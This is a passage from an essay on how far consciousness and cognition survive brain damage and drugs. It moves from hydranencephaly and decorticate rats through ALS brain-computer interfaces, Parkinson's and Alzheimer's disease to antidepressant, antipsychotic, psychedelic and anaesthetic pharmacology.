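Still, the woman in Shandong was plainly conscious, though she may have had only a fifth of the usual number of neurons. Yet losing far fewer neurons in the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma. A margin of error for consciousness stated as a percentage of all the brain's neurons would therefore be close to meaningless.

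### Children with almost no cortex

The brainstem normally survives in hydranencephaly, often with the thalamus and small remnants of cortex. Doctors have sometimes confused the condition with extreme hydrocephalus. In 1965, Lorber reported a boy who seemed to have no hemispheres, but his right hemisphere expanded fully after a shunt operation. The boy's IQ was 66.

Children with hydranencephaly, who really have no hemispheres, do much worse. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* describes two from a paper published in 2000. One needed a feeding tube but turned his head towards sounds, music and the prick of a needle. The other showed no definite awareness of his surroundings and did not follow objects with his eyes. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* found no report of a child with hydranencephaly and normal intelligence.

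Other children respond to far more. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues described four children aged 5 to 17 who had little or no cortex. Doctors had diagnosed all four as vegetative. According to Masi, they followed faces and toys with their eyes, told their mothers or carers apart from other people, and smiled or cried at different pieces of music. One seemed to recognize their own reflection. Shewmon's team suggested that the brainstem and nearby structures had taken over some of the cortex's normal work. They also suspected that the diagnosis can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect no awareness give a child little stimulation and don't look for a response. These four had mothers or adoptive carers who gave them constant attention.

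The Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker read thousands of messages from an online group for parents of children with hydranencephaly, and in 2004 he spent a week with five of the families. He reported in 2007 that the children were awake and alert, and that their expressions fitted what was happening around them. When a familiar adult played with them, they could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. They fussed, arched their backs or cried when something was unpleasant. Some had a favourite toy, tune or video, and a few could use a switch to turn a toy on.

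Parents who write to a support group are probably not typical, and they may read too much into a smile. But Shewmon's team were clinicians who examined the children themselves, and telling people apart is more than a reflex like pulling away from a needle.

Remaining scraps of cortex might explain the abilities of children with hydranencephaly. Masi notes that a remnant of the frontal lobe was visible on a scan from Shewmon's paper. Merker replied that the remnants do not match the abilities, because these children usually hear better than they see, although the disease tends to destroy the auditory cortex and spare some of the visual cortex. This is a good reason to think their hearing depends on the brainstem, but the remnants could still contribute to their other abilities.

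### Rats without a cortex

In experiments on animals, researchers can remove the cortex and check the brain afterwards for remnants. Most of these experiments used newborn rats. In a summary quoted in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, Craig Ferris and colleagues (2019) write that the rats grow to normal size, eat, drink, sleep, respond to sights and sounds, mate and care for their young, with minor problems of movement and coordination.

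Rats without a cortex lose some abilities. In 1984 Ian Whishaw and Bryan Kolb trained rats to escape from a pool of water. Those without a cortex could learn to swim to a platform they could see, but not to find a hidden one from its position in the room, which normal rats learn quickly.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp once gave 16 students two rats each, one normal and one without a cortex, and asked them to work out which was which. Twelve got it wrong. The students probably did see a difference, although writers usually tell this story to show that nobody can. If they had all been guessing, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance of twelve or more wrong answers. More likely, they took the livelier behaviour of the rats without a cortex as a sign of health.

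### Merker's argument

Damage to the upper brainstem might cause coma because the brainstem activates the cortex, which then produces experience, or because the brainstem itself supports experience. We can't tell which explanation is right from patients with an ordinary brain, because both structures stop working at the same time. Cases of hydranencephaly can help, because these children have a working brainstem but almost no cortex for it to activate.

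Merker argues that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An animal has to decide what to do next, and it can usually do only one thing at a time.
2. To decide well, it has to combine three kinds of information: what its body needs, where things are around it, and which movements are possible.
3. These come together in the upper brainstem. A part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus contains a map of the space around the body, and it lies next to regions that deal with hunger, fear, pain and other needs.
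4. The result is a single, constantly updated model of the world with the animal's own body at the centre. Having such a model is what it is to be conscious.
5. The cortex adds detail to the model, but a simpler version can exist without it.

He also draws on a 1966 experiment in which James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains. The cats ignored everything in the opposite half of their field of view. Sprague then destroyed the superior colliculus on the *other* side, and the cats began turning towards objects in the neglected half again. So the midbrain on the injured side had still been able to guide the cat, but something was suppressing it. The brainstem of an adult who loses cortex may therefore be capable of more than the person's behaviour suggests.

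Steps 1 to 3 are claims about anatomy and behaviour that researchers can check. Most of the disagreement is about step 4. It identifies experience with a job the brain does, so it has the same weakness as functionalism. A person who accepts that the brainstem builds the model can still deny that having the model involves any experience.

### Responding without feeling

Critics of Merker can cite blindsight. Some people whose visual cortex is destroyed say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can point to a light there much more accurately than chance. Their eyes still send signals to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, among other places. If the midbrain can guide a person's hand towards a light they do not consciously see, it might also guide a child's eyes towards a face the child does not consciously see.

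A defender of Merker can reply that a blindsight patient's report depends on the cortex. When the patient says "I see nothing", this shows that the information has not reached the parts of the brain that produce speech, but it does not strictly show that the midbrain has no experience of its own. The defender still needs other evidence that the midbrain has experience, and a child with hydranencephaly can't report having any.

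Laughter is perhaps stronger evidence of experience than pointing, because it suggests that the child likes something as well as detecting it. But a brainstem can produce the movements of laughing or crying by itself, and some patients with brain damage burst into tears while insisting that they aren't sad. The children's preferences and learning make experience more plausible than reflexes alone would, but they don't come close to settling whether the children have it. Doctors who are unsure still have an obvious reason to treat the children's pain.

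If Merker is right, children born with almost no cortex can still be phenomenally conscious, so the margin of error for consciousness would be very large. The margin for cognitive ability would be much smaller, since these children never learn to speak.

### Does the brain produce the mind?

Some writers think cases like these count against the view that the brain produces the mind. Forsdyke argues that if the brain stores memories, a tiny brain should store few of them, yet people with "5%" of the usual tissue seem to remember as much as anyone. He suggests taking seriously the idea that memories are stored outside the body, as a computer stores files in the cloud, although he himself would bet on storage inside the brain. His argument fails if the 5 per cent figure is wrong, and Lorber later estimated that the mathematics student had 56 per cent of the usual tissue.

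Nahm and colleagues note that patients who lose a hemisphere to surgery do not seem to lose half of their memories, and that current theories do not clearly explain why. But they could not find a peer-reviewed paper that directly examined how these patients keep their autobiographical memories, and until someone tests this properly, it is too early to say that there is anything to explain.

Masi, who thinks the brain might only transmit the mind, argues that if the brain produced abstract thought and planning, they would be the first abilities to fail when it is damaged. He is struck by how often they survive. He also complains that neuroscientists invoke plasticity whenever a patient does surprisingly well, without showing that it happened. That is sometimes a fair complaint, but much of the ability preserved in hydrocephalus may not depend on plasticity, because compressed tissue that is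 still connected can keep working as before.

In *The Immortal Mind* (2025), written with Denyse O'Leary, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argues that perception, movement and emotion depend on the brain but that reason and free will belong to an immaterial soul. He has described patients of his who think normally with much of the brain missing, and he observes that seizures make people twitch, smell things or feel afraid, but never make them do calculus. A neurologist would answer that calculus needs many brain regions to work together in a precise order, which a seizure disrupts. Brain damage can also take away abstract reasoning, as it does in dementia.

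Karina Kofman and Michael Levin, in *Robustness of the Mind-Body Interface*, are much more careful. They collect cases that current models did not predict, including hydrocephalus, and say these "at the very least stretch existing frameworks". Witt, in *Scientists Dare To Hint That the Mind Can’t Just Be the Brain*, reads their paper as a quiet attack on equating the mind with the brain, but also quotes them as drawing "no firm conclusions". Kofman and Levin judge a theory by whether it predicts such cases. They compare a theory that can only accommodate them afterwards to the old astronomy that kept adding small circles (epicycles) to the planets' orbits.

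The ordinary view, that thinking depends on neurons and their connections, fits these cases better than is sometimes suggested. It predicts that people whose hemispheres are compressed but still connected, as in hydrocephalus, will often do well, and that people whose hemispheres are absent, as in hydranencephaly, will not. Doctors do find this difference between the two conditions. A theory in which the brain merely receives the mind needs an extra assumption to explain why no child without hemispheres has ever learned a language.

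## ALS, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease

Neurodegenerative diseases kill neurons over years, which gives the brain more time to adjust than it has after a stroke or a wound. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly kills the cells that control the muscles. Parkinson's disease kills cells that supply dopamine, a neurotransmitter that helps control movement. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory circuits first and then much of the cortex.

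### Which cells die in ALS

Two groups of cells degenerate in ALS, according to *Synaptopathy*. Upper motor neurons start in the motor cortex and send fibres to the brainstem and spinal cord. Lower motor neurons carry the signal from there to the muscles. As both groups die, the muscles weaken, and most patients die within five years because they can no longer breathe. A ventilator can keep them alive longer.

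Thought can continue because these neurons mostly carry commands out of the brain. The thalamus, most of the cortex and the arousal system in the upper brainstem can keep working without them, and the senses keep supplying information. A patient may hear a question and think of an answer but have no way to give it.

But ALS often affects the mind too. In *Alzheimer's Disease Co-Pathology and Cognitive Impairment in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, 28 per cent of 192 patients had cognitive impairment alone, 8 per cent had behavioural changes alone, 8 per cent had both, and 15 per cent had frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the frontal and temporal lobes that changes behaviour and language. The other 41 per cent had no cognitive or behavioural impairment. *Mild cognitive impairment in presymptomatic amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports frontotemporal dementia in up to 10 to 15 per cent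 of patients.

Estimates of milder problems depend on the patients and the test. *Coping as a resource to allow for psychosocial adjustment in fatal disease* found mild cognitive impairment in only 15.6 per cent of patients and 6.9 per cent of healthy people. None of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, so the group was probably healthier than usual.

Paralysis itself doesn't seem to cause the cognitive decline in ALS. Bampton, McHutchison and colleagues (2024), in *The Basis of Cognitive and Behavioral Dysfunction in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, link it to deposits of the protein TDP-43 outside the motor areas. *Repeated cognitive assessments show stable function over time in patients with ALS* found that test scores held steady, even though ALS progressively destroys movement. However, patients with cognitive impairment tend to die sooner, which can make the scores of those who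 return for more tests look better.

### Communicating without muscles

People in a locked-in state are almost completely paralysed but can usually still signal with their eyes. ALS can cause this, and so can a lesion at the front of the pons that cuts the fibres to the muscles. Damage towards the back of the pons can cause coma instead. In a *completely* locked-in state, people lose even their eye movements. Doctors then cannot detect consciousness from behaviour, as Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*.

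A brain-computer interface can turn recorded brain activity into a choice, such as "yes" or a letter. For years, interfaces that worked for locked-in patients failed for completely locked-in ones. Some researchers suspected that these patients stopped forming intentions after a long time in which nothing they tried had any effect.

In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues claimed that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions through an interface that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Spüler (2019) reanalysed the data and disputed the claim in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*. The journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2019), which mentioned allegations that the team had collected data selectively. Two months later the journal retracted the 2017 paper. According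 to *Retraction* (2019), the University of Tübingen and Germany's main research funder had found scientific misconduct. The team stood by its conclusions and said it would challenge the misconduct findings in court.

By then Chaudhary and Birbaumer were already working on another study, which recorded directly from neurons. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, describe a man in his thirties with ALS who had used a ventilator since 2016. By February 2019 he could no longer communicate reliably with his eyes. The next month, surgeons implanted two grids of 64 electrodes each in areas of his cortex that help control movement.

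At first the team asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, but this produced no consistent signal. After almost three months they played him a tone that rose and fell with the firing rate of some of his neurons. He learned to raise the pitch for "yes" and lower it for "no". Within three weeks he was choosing letters as a synthetic voice read out the options.

In the practice rounds before spelling, the patient moved the tone the right way in 86.6 per cent of trials. He spelled intelligible messages on 44 of the 107 days when he tried, at about one character a minute. He asked for goulash soup, a beer through his feeding tube and a loud album by the band Tool, and he told his four-year-old son that he loved him.

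Three members of the team judged which messages were intelligible. Independent judges would have been better, given the earlier misconduct findings. But luck could hardly explain the results. In his first three days of spelling, the man correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. The speller had 30 options, so random choices would produce a particular five-letter name about once in 24 million attempts.

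He may not have been completely locked in. Electrical recordings showed slight differences between his eye movements for "yes" and "no", though only across tens of trials. He also had a variant of ALS that mainly attacks the lower motor neurons, and a brain scan showed no shrinkage, so his cortex may have been healthier than that of many patients. On 28 of the 135 days the team worked with him, he could not control the tone well enough to start spelling. The disease, the long loss of feedback from his muscles or a problem with attention might explain this.

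Other researchers got a similar result with a different method. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months as they used an interface based on the brain's responses to flickering lights. One of them could still use it to answer yes-or-no questions after becoming completely locked in. Together with the speller, this is good evidence that intentions can survive without movement, but two patients are too few to tell how often they do.

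Interfaces work much faster for people who can still try to speak. In 2024, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man with ALS whose speech was very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and rated 92 per cent of them as at least mostly correct. He also kept a full-time job.

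Some of the fluency comes from the software, which chooses likely English sentences. However, the man could check each sentence against what he had meant to say. He can still move his face, so his case does not show what happens in complete paralysis.

Decoding speech from the brain may not always require a person to try to speak. In 2025, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reported that researchers had decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, though less accurately than sentences they tried to say.

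### Does a mind need a moving body?

Some philosophers think the mind depends on bodily action. Noë argues in *Precis of Action in Perception* (2006) that perceiving is a kind of skilful bodily activity. On this view, a tomato looks round partly because the viewer knows how its appearance would change if they moved.

Aizawa (2010) objects in *Consciousness* that paralysed people still perceive things. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles. He could not move or breathe unaided, but afterwards he described what had happened around him. Surgical patients sometimes have a similar experience when the anaesthetic fails but the muscle relaxant works.

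If perception required movement, Smith should have perceived nothing while paralysed. Noë can reply that it requires only *knowledge* of how movement changes what one senses, and Aizawa quotes him denying that action is necessary. A paralysed person could keep this knowledge, but it could also be stored entirely in the brain. The body would then matter only because the person once learned from it.

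Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, reject that conclusion. They defend enactivism, the view that an organism has a mind because it actively maintains itself and treats things as good or bad for it. A locked-in patient still does this. Hunger, pain and an uncomfortable position matter to him, and he can direct his attention and make choices. They therefore argue that patients keep their agency when paralysis removes their movement.

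Thompson and Cosmelli (2012), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, give another reason to include the body. They ask what a vat would have to do to keep a disembodied brain working normally:

1. It would have to send more blood to each region as that region became more active.
2. It would have to supply oxygen and glucose, remove waste and keep many other chemicals within narrow limits.
3. The brain's needs depend on its own activity from moment to moment, so the brain and the vat would have to regulate each other.
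4. A vat that could do all this would be a substitute body.

Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the minimal system for consciousness includes a living body. The philosopher Ned Block would reply that the body only enables the brain to produce experience, as a power station enables a lamp to shine. Thompson and Cosmelli think the brain and body are too entangled for anyone to explain consciousness by the brain alone.

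We can't use paralysis to decide between these views, because every locked-in patient has a living body. Artificial organs are a slightly better test. People can be awake and talking with a mechanical pump in place of their heart, and many ALS patients think clearly while a ventilator breathes for them. So the mind can keep working with fairly crude substitutes for some bodily functions. But nobody has replaced all bodily functions at once, and Thompson and Cosmelli could count each machine as part of a substitute body.

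### How much dopamine people lose before they notice

The dopamine neurons that matter most for movement are in the substantia nigra, part of the midbrain. Their fibres run to the striatum, which lies deep in the hemispheres and includes the caudate and the putamen. When enough of these neurons die, people with Parkinson's disease become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor.

Estimates of the loss when these symptoms begin depend on what researchers measure:

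- **Neurons in the substantia nigra:** about 30 per cent, according to the post-mortem studies that *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons* reviews. Many articles give 50 per cent or more.
- **Dopamine in the caudate:** 68 to 82 per cent, according to an older post-mortem study in the same review.
- **Dopamine transporters in the putamen:** about 60 per cent. These proteins carry dopamine back into the fibres that released it, and scans can measure them in living people. *Longitudinal Network Changes and Phenoconversion Risk in Isolated REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* uses 40 per cent of the normal level as a threshold for early Parkinson's disease.

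The fibres probably fail before the cell bodies, which would explain why the striatum loses so much more than the substantia nigra. All these figures are rough because the post-mortem studies worked backwards from the brains of people who had usually died years after their symptoms began. Scans and post-mortem studies also give different results for later stages. *Dopamine Transporter Imaging, Current Status of a Potential Biomarker* reports that post-mortem studies found almost no dopamine fibres in the upper striatum four years after diagnosis. In scans of people who had had symptoms for four to seven years, about half of the dopamine function in the putamen remained.

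*Nanomedicine in the Face of Parkinson's Disease* describes several ways the brain may compensate for losing dopamine neurons. Surviving neurons make more dopamine and take less of it back, so it spreads further. The cells that receive it grow more receptors. Fibres from hundreds of neurons also overlap at each site in the striatum, so losing a few has little effect.

Dopamine levels could even stay nearly constant if the surviving cells did not change at all, because each fibre both releases dopamine and removes it. Let $n$ be the fraction of fibres that survive, $r$ the rate at which a full set of fibres releases dopamine and $u$ the strength with which they take it back. Let $k$ be the strength of all other ways of removing it. The level $C$ settles where release equals removal:

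$$nr = nuC + kC, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{nr}{nu+k}.$$

If $k$ is small, losing fibres reduces release and removal by almost the same proportion. For the invented values $r = u = 1$ and $k = 0.05$, the level is 0.95 with all the fibres, 0.91 with half of them and 0.80 with a fifth, but 0.50 with a twentieth. *Nigrostriatal dopaminergic vulnerability in Parkinson's disease* lists this effect, called passive stabilization, among the ways the brain compensates.

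Researchers disagree about how much the brain compensates for lost dopamine. According to *Preservation of Extracellular and Tissue Dopamine During Tyrosine Hydroxylase Loss*, the striatum speeds up its use of dopamine only after movement problems begin. In a rat model of Parkinson's disease, the study found compensation only in the substantia nigra. *Levodopa treatment* raises the possibility that people normally have more dopamine in the striatum than they need for basic movement, in which case they could lose a lot of it without needing to compensate.

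The early losses may also do more harm than they seem to. Many people with Parkinson's disease lose their sense of smell or start acting out their dreams years before diagnosis, although these problems partly involve other brain systems. Many later develop dementia.

Treatment for Parkinson's disease suggests that many movements do not need dopamine to arrive at exactly the normal moments. Healthy neurons adjust their dopamine release within fractions of a second. Levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, can restore much of a patient's movement for years, even though patients take it only a few times a day. The timing of doses matters more as the disease progresses, because each dose wears off sooner and many patients develop involuntary movements.

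### Alzheimer's disease and cognitive reserve

In Alzheimer's disease, protein deposits build up in the brain as plaques of amyloid between neurons and tangles of tau inside them. The brain also loses synapses and neurons. Doctors have known for decades that some people with many deposits have no dementia.

In 1988 Robert Katzman and colleagues reported on 137 nursing-home residents whose brains they had examined after death. Ten had many plaques in the cortex, although their mental abilities had been among the best in the home. Their brains were heavier than those of the comparison group and contained more large neurons. These residents may have started life with more neurons, or the disease may have killed fewer.

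David Snowdon's Nun Study followed 678 American Catholic sisters. One of them, known as Sister Bernadette, did well on cognitive tests in her early eighties and died soon afterwards of a heart attack. The tangles in her cortex had reached the most advanced of the six stages that pathologists use to grade their spread.

Moderate Alzheimer's pathology is common in older people with normal test scores, though cases like Sister Bernadette's are rare. David Bennett and colleagues examined the brains of 134 older people who had shown no cognitive impairment. They reported in 2006 that 36 per cent had enough deposits for an intermediate likelihood of Alzheimer's disease by the standard criteria, and only two people (1.5 per cent) had enough for a high likelihood.

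The neuropsychologist Yaakov Stern attributes some of these differences to cognitive reserve, the ability to keep performing well despite damage because the brain does tasks flexibly or efficiently. He distinguishes this from brain reserve, which means having more neurons and synapses to lose. In 1992 Stern and colleagues compared patients with equally severe dementia. Those with more education had lower blood flow towards the back of the cortex, which suggested that their disease was more advanced. Education might therefore have helped them cope with it.

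But education might only raise people's starting scores, not slow their decline. Suppose a doctor diagnoses dementia when a score falls below 50, and two women each lose 5 points a year. If one starts at 100 and the other at 80, the first reaches the threshold four years later. In 2019, Robert Wilson and colleagues found that among nearly 2,900 older people, those with more education started with higher scores but did not decline more slowly.

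Having many deposits is also different from losing many neurons. In 1996 Teresa Gómez-Isla and colleagues counted neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which carries signals into the hippocampus. They found no loss with age in people with normal cognition. People with very mild dementia had lost about 60 per cent of the neurons in one layer, and people with severe dementia had lost about 90 per cent. People with heavy pathology and normal scores may therefore have kept most of these cells. If so, their brains tolerated plaques and tangles, but may not have had to tolerate the loss of many neurons.

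### Where the tolerance ends

A second disease can use up whatever reserve is left, so two kinds of brain damage can do more harm together than either would suggest alone. In 1997 Snowdon's team studied 61 nuns who had enough deposits in their brains for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Dementia affected 57 per cent of those without any strokes and 93 per cent of those who had one or two tiny strokes deep in the brain. Strokes had much less effect on nuns without Alzheimer's pathology.

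Reserve may also make the eventual decline steeper. Charles Hall and colleagues (2007) studied 117 people who developed dementia. Each extra year of education delayed the start of rapid memory decline by about 0.21 years, but sped up the later decline by 0.10 points a year. At those rates, someone with eight more years of schooling would start declining rapidly 1.7 years later and then lose an extra 0.8 points a year. This may be because their disease is already further advanced when their memory starts to fail.

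People can lose their memory and still be conscious. In 2014 Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Justin Feinstein and Daniel Tranel showed sad and happy films to 17 people with Alzheimer's disease. The patients soon forgot much of what they had seen, but their sadness or happiness lasted longer than their memory of the films. They could say how they felt, which is good evidence that they were having experiences they would not remember.

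Personality can change separately from memory. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) questioned 248 relatives of people with ALS, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when moral traits such as honesty or kindness had changed. Memory loss had no measurable effect on this judgment. Relatives saw the most change in people with frontotemporal dementia and the least in people with ALS. The study measured how families see a patient, so it does not settle whether the patient is literally the same person.

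In the final stage of Alzheimer's disease, people may speak only a few words and be unable to walk or sit up. They have lost most of what made their psychology distinctive, but they still sleep and wake, and many turn towards a voice or wince in pain. Like children who have almost no cortex, they cannot tell anyone what they experience.

It is also hard to tell whether a silent patient's memories are gone or only inaccessible. Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson (2021) collected 124 reports of people with dementia who unexpectedly became lucid, usually within days of death. In more than 80 per cent of the reports, witnesses said the person's memory and ability to converse had fully returned. Witnesses may exaggerate, and striking cases are more likely to be reported. But if even a few of the reports are accurate, some memories can survive long after a patient loses the ability to express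 them.

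## Psychiatric drugs, psychedelics and anaesthetics

Unlike a lesion, a drug usually leaves all the cells alive but changes how one kind of molecule works wherever it occurs in the brain. This shifts huge numbers of cells in the same direction at once, so their errors can't cancel out. Researchers can therefore use drugs to test how exact a chemical setting has to be. They can also compare a drug with a placebo, and people can usually describe its effects, at least after it wears off.

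Positron emission tomography (PET) shows how large the chemical change is. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to one kind of protein, and a scanner measures how much of it binds. They scan the person again after a dose of a drug that binds to the same protein. If 80 per cent less tracer binds, the drug occupies about 80 per cent of the protein's binding sites.

### Antidepressants

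Most common antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the neurotransmitter serotonin back into the cells that released it. Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm (2021), in *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, reviewed 17 brain-imaging studies of ten antidepressants in 294 people. Occupancy rose quickly at low doses and levelled off at about 80 per cent, at roughly the lowest dose that doctors usually recommend. The results fit a simple curve:

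$$O(x) = \frac{O_{\max}\,x}{K + x}$$

Here $x$ is the dose, $O_{\max}$ is the highest occupancy the drug can reach, and $K$ is the dose that produces half of that. In one study of citalopram, $K$ was 3.4 mg. Average occupancy was 67 per cent in two people who took 5 mg a day and 87 per cent in two who took 60 mg, so twelve times the dose added only 20 percentage points.

Someone on an ordinary dose may therefore have only a fifth of these transporters free for months or years. They are still awake, remember their past and can often work as usual. Some people have nausea or sexual problems, or feel their emotions less strongly. Sørensen and colleagues describe the benefit for depression as modest compared with placebo. *PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* puts the occupancy an antidepressant needs at 70 to 80 per cent. Higher occupancy does not reliably mean more benefit. In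 a trial described in *Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate in the treatment of social anxiety*, escitalopram occupied 78 per cent of the transporters on average, and occupancy did not correlate with how much a patient's anxiety improved.

Blocking 80 per cent of the transporters does not change serotonin signals by 80 per cent. The equation for dopamine levels in Parkinson's disease gives a rough idea of the effect. With the same invented values, cutting reuptake from 1 to 0.2 raises the neurotransmitter level about fourfold, from 0.95 to $1/(0.2+0.05) = 4$. The real increase is smaller, at least in the first weeks, because serotonin neurons detect the rise and fire less.

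The brain also adjusts to the drug. About half of the people who stop or reduce an antidepressant have withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, irritability or flu-like illness, according to Sørensen and colleagues. One proposed cause is that the transporters become free again faster than the brain can readjust. If so, the brain tolerates blocked transporters partly because it compensates for them.

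### Antipsychotics and lithium

Antipsychotic drugs bind to the dopamine D2 receptor, and most block it. They can reduce hallucinations and delusions but can also cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness. *EANM perspective on clinical PET and SPECT imaging in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* gives the best range of D2 occupancy as 65 to 80 per cent in young patients and about 50 to 60 per cent in older patients.

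Siafis, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Antipsychotic dose, dopamine D2 receptor occupancy and extrapyramidal side-effects*, combined 110 trials with 37,193 participants. The risk of movement problems rose substantially once occupancy passed 75 to 85 per cent. At 30 mg of haloperidol a day, the odds of these problems were 7.6 times as high as on placebo. If 5 per cent of people on placebo had them, about 28 per cent would have them at that dose. (The team estimated occupancy from each dose and did not scan the patients, so the threshold is approximate.)

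This threshold is close to one older estimate of how much dopamine the caudate has lost when Parkinson's symptoms begin. A brain can apparently lose most of its dopamine signal, through disease or a drug, before movement suffers noticeably. Aripiprazole is an exception, because it occupies most D2 receptors but causes few movement problems. It activates the receptors weakly instead of silencing them, so the strength of the remaining signal seems to matter more than the number of receptors occupied.

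Lithium, which doctors prescribe to prevent episodes of mania and depression, has a much narrower safe range. Doctors usually aim for a blood level of 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre. Above about 1.5, patients may develop a coarse tremor, slurred speech and confusion, and higher levels can cause seizures, coma and death. Some survivors have permanent damage to the cerebellum. Lithium can therefore be dangerous at about a hundredth of the normal concentration of sodium in blood, which is about 140 millimoles per litre.

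As the dose of citalopram rises, its effect on its main target levels off because few free transporters are left for it to block. Lithium, a small ion, enters cells and interferes with several enzymes, so raising its dose continues to cause new harmful effects. How much chemical change the brain can tolerate therefore depends on which processes the change affects.

### Psychedelics

LSD and psilocybin (the drug in "magic mushrooms") change experience far more than an antidepressant does. Both activate the 5-HT2A receptor, one of the brain's many serotonin receptors. In 1998 Franz Vollenweider and colleagues gave volunteers ketanserin, which blocks this receptor, before psilocybin, and the ketanserin prevented the psychedelic effects. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, did not prevent them.

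In 2019 Martin Madsen and colleagues gave eight volunteers psilocybin and used PET to measure what share of the 5-HT2A receptors in the cortex it occupied. The share reached up to 72 per cent, and people with higher occupancy reported more intense experiences. But a drug called lisuride also activates this receptor and does not cause a psychedelic experience at ordinary doses, so how a drug activates the receptor must matter too.

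Researchers know the beginning of the route from receptor to experience better than the end:

1. 5-HT2A receptors are common on large neurons in the cortex that send signals to other regions. Psychedelics make many of these neurons easier to excite.
2. Activity within brain networks becomes less coordinated, and networks that normally work separately become harder to tell apart.
3. People see patterns with their eyes closed, or see objects shimmer and change shape. At high doses, they may lose the sense of being a self separate from the world.

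In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues repeatedly scanned seven people and found that psilocybin changed the links between brain regions more than three times as much as a stimulant did. The change was largest in the default-mode network, which is active when people think about themselves. In an earlier study of 20 volunteers who took LSD, Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues found that the link between two regions connected with that network tended to weaken most in people whose sense of self dissolved most.

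These correlations do not explain why a change in the network would feel like losing oneself. Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston suggest that the brain normally interprets its input using strong expectations, including expectations about the self, and that psychedelics weaken these expectations. The idea fits many reports, but researchers have not confirmed it.

People on psychedelics are clearly conscious. They can often talk during the experience and describe it in detail afterwards, and their usual perception and sense of self normally return within a day. So phenomenal consciousness survives a chemical change that greatly alters both. A brain copy with the wrong 5-HT2A receptor settings might be conscious but have a very different mental life from the original.

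### How anaesthetics work

General anaesthetics make just under 4 per cent of humanity unconscious each year, according to *Consciousness Re-bound* (Kelz, 2022). That is about 300 million people, and nearly all of them wake with their memories and personality intact.

Anaesthetics act on several kinds of protein in the membranes of neurons. Propofol, etomidate, isoflurane and sevoflurane mainly strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's chief inhibitory neurotransmitter. GABA opens a channel called the GABA-A receptor, which lets chloride ions into the neuron and makes it less likely to fire. These drugs keep the channel open longer. In slices of rodent brain, surgical concentrations of gases like isoflurane make the inhibitory currents last roughly two or three times as long. Ketamine and xenon block NMDA receptors, so glutamate excites neurons less. *Xenon and modern anesthesiology* (Teper,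 Perz and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which xenon fits into at least three pockets in the part of the NMDA receptor that normally binds glycine, a molecule the receptor needs in order to open.

Experiments with genetically altered mice provide good evidence that GABA-A receptors matter for anaesthesia. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed a single amino acid in one part of the receptor. The anaesthetics propofol and etomidate then no longer stopped the mice from pulling away from a painful pinch, and kept them unconscious for a shorter time. Without the drugs, the mice seemed normal. A small molecular change can therefore greatly alter a drug's effects while barely affecting the animal's ordinary behaviour.

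Nobody fully understands how these changes in single cells end consciousness. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, summarize a common view that different anaesthetics first act on different proteins but all cause a breakdown of communication across the brain. Laura Lewis and colleagues saw something like this in 2012, when they recorded from neurons in three epilepsy patients receiving propofol. As the patients stopped responding to sounds, slow waves suddenly appeared in the cortex, as they do in cortex that surgeons have disconnected. Neurons could fire only during a short part of each wave, and distant areas reached that part at different times. Within minutes the neurons' average firing rate had recovered but the patients remained unresponsive, so the timing of the activity probably mattered more than the amount.

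### A steep dose-response curve

Anaesthetists measure the strength of a gas by its minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC. This is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts their skin. It is about 1.2 per cent for isoflurane and 71 per cent for xenon. Around 95 per cent of patients lie still at 1.3 times the MAC. A standard curve for this kind of response is

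$$P(C) = \frac{C^{\gamma}}{C^{\gamma} + C_{50}^{\gamma}},$$

where $P$ is the proportion who do not respond at concentration $C$, $C_{50}$ is the concentration at which half do not, and $\gamma$ sets the steepness. Setting $P$ to 0.95 at $1.3\,C_{50}$ gives a $\gamma$ of about 11. The same curve predicts that only about 8 per cent of patients would lie still at 0.8 times the MAC. For comparison, the occupancy curve for antidepressants has a $\gamma$ of 1, and on that curve the dose would have to rise more than 200-fold to go from 8 to 95 per cent of the maximum.

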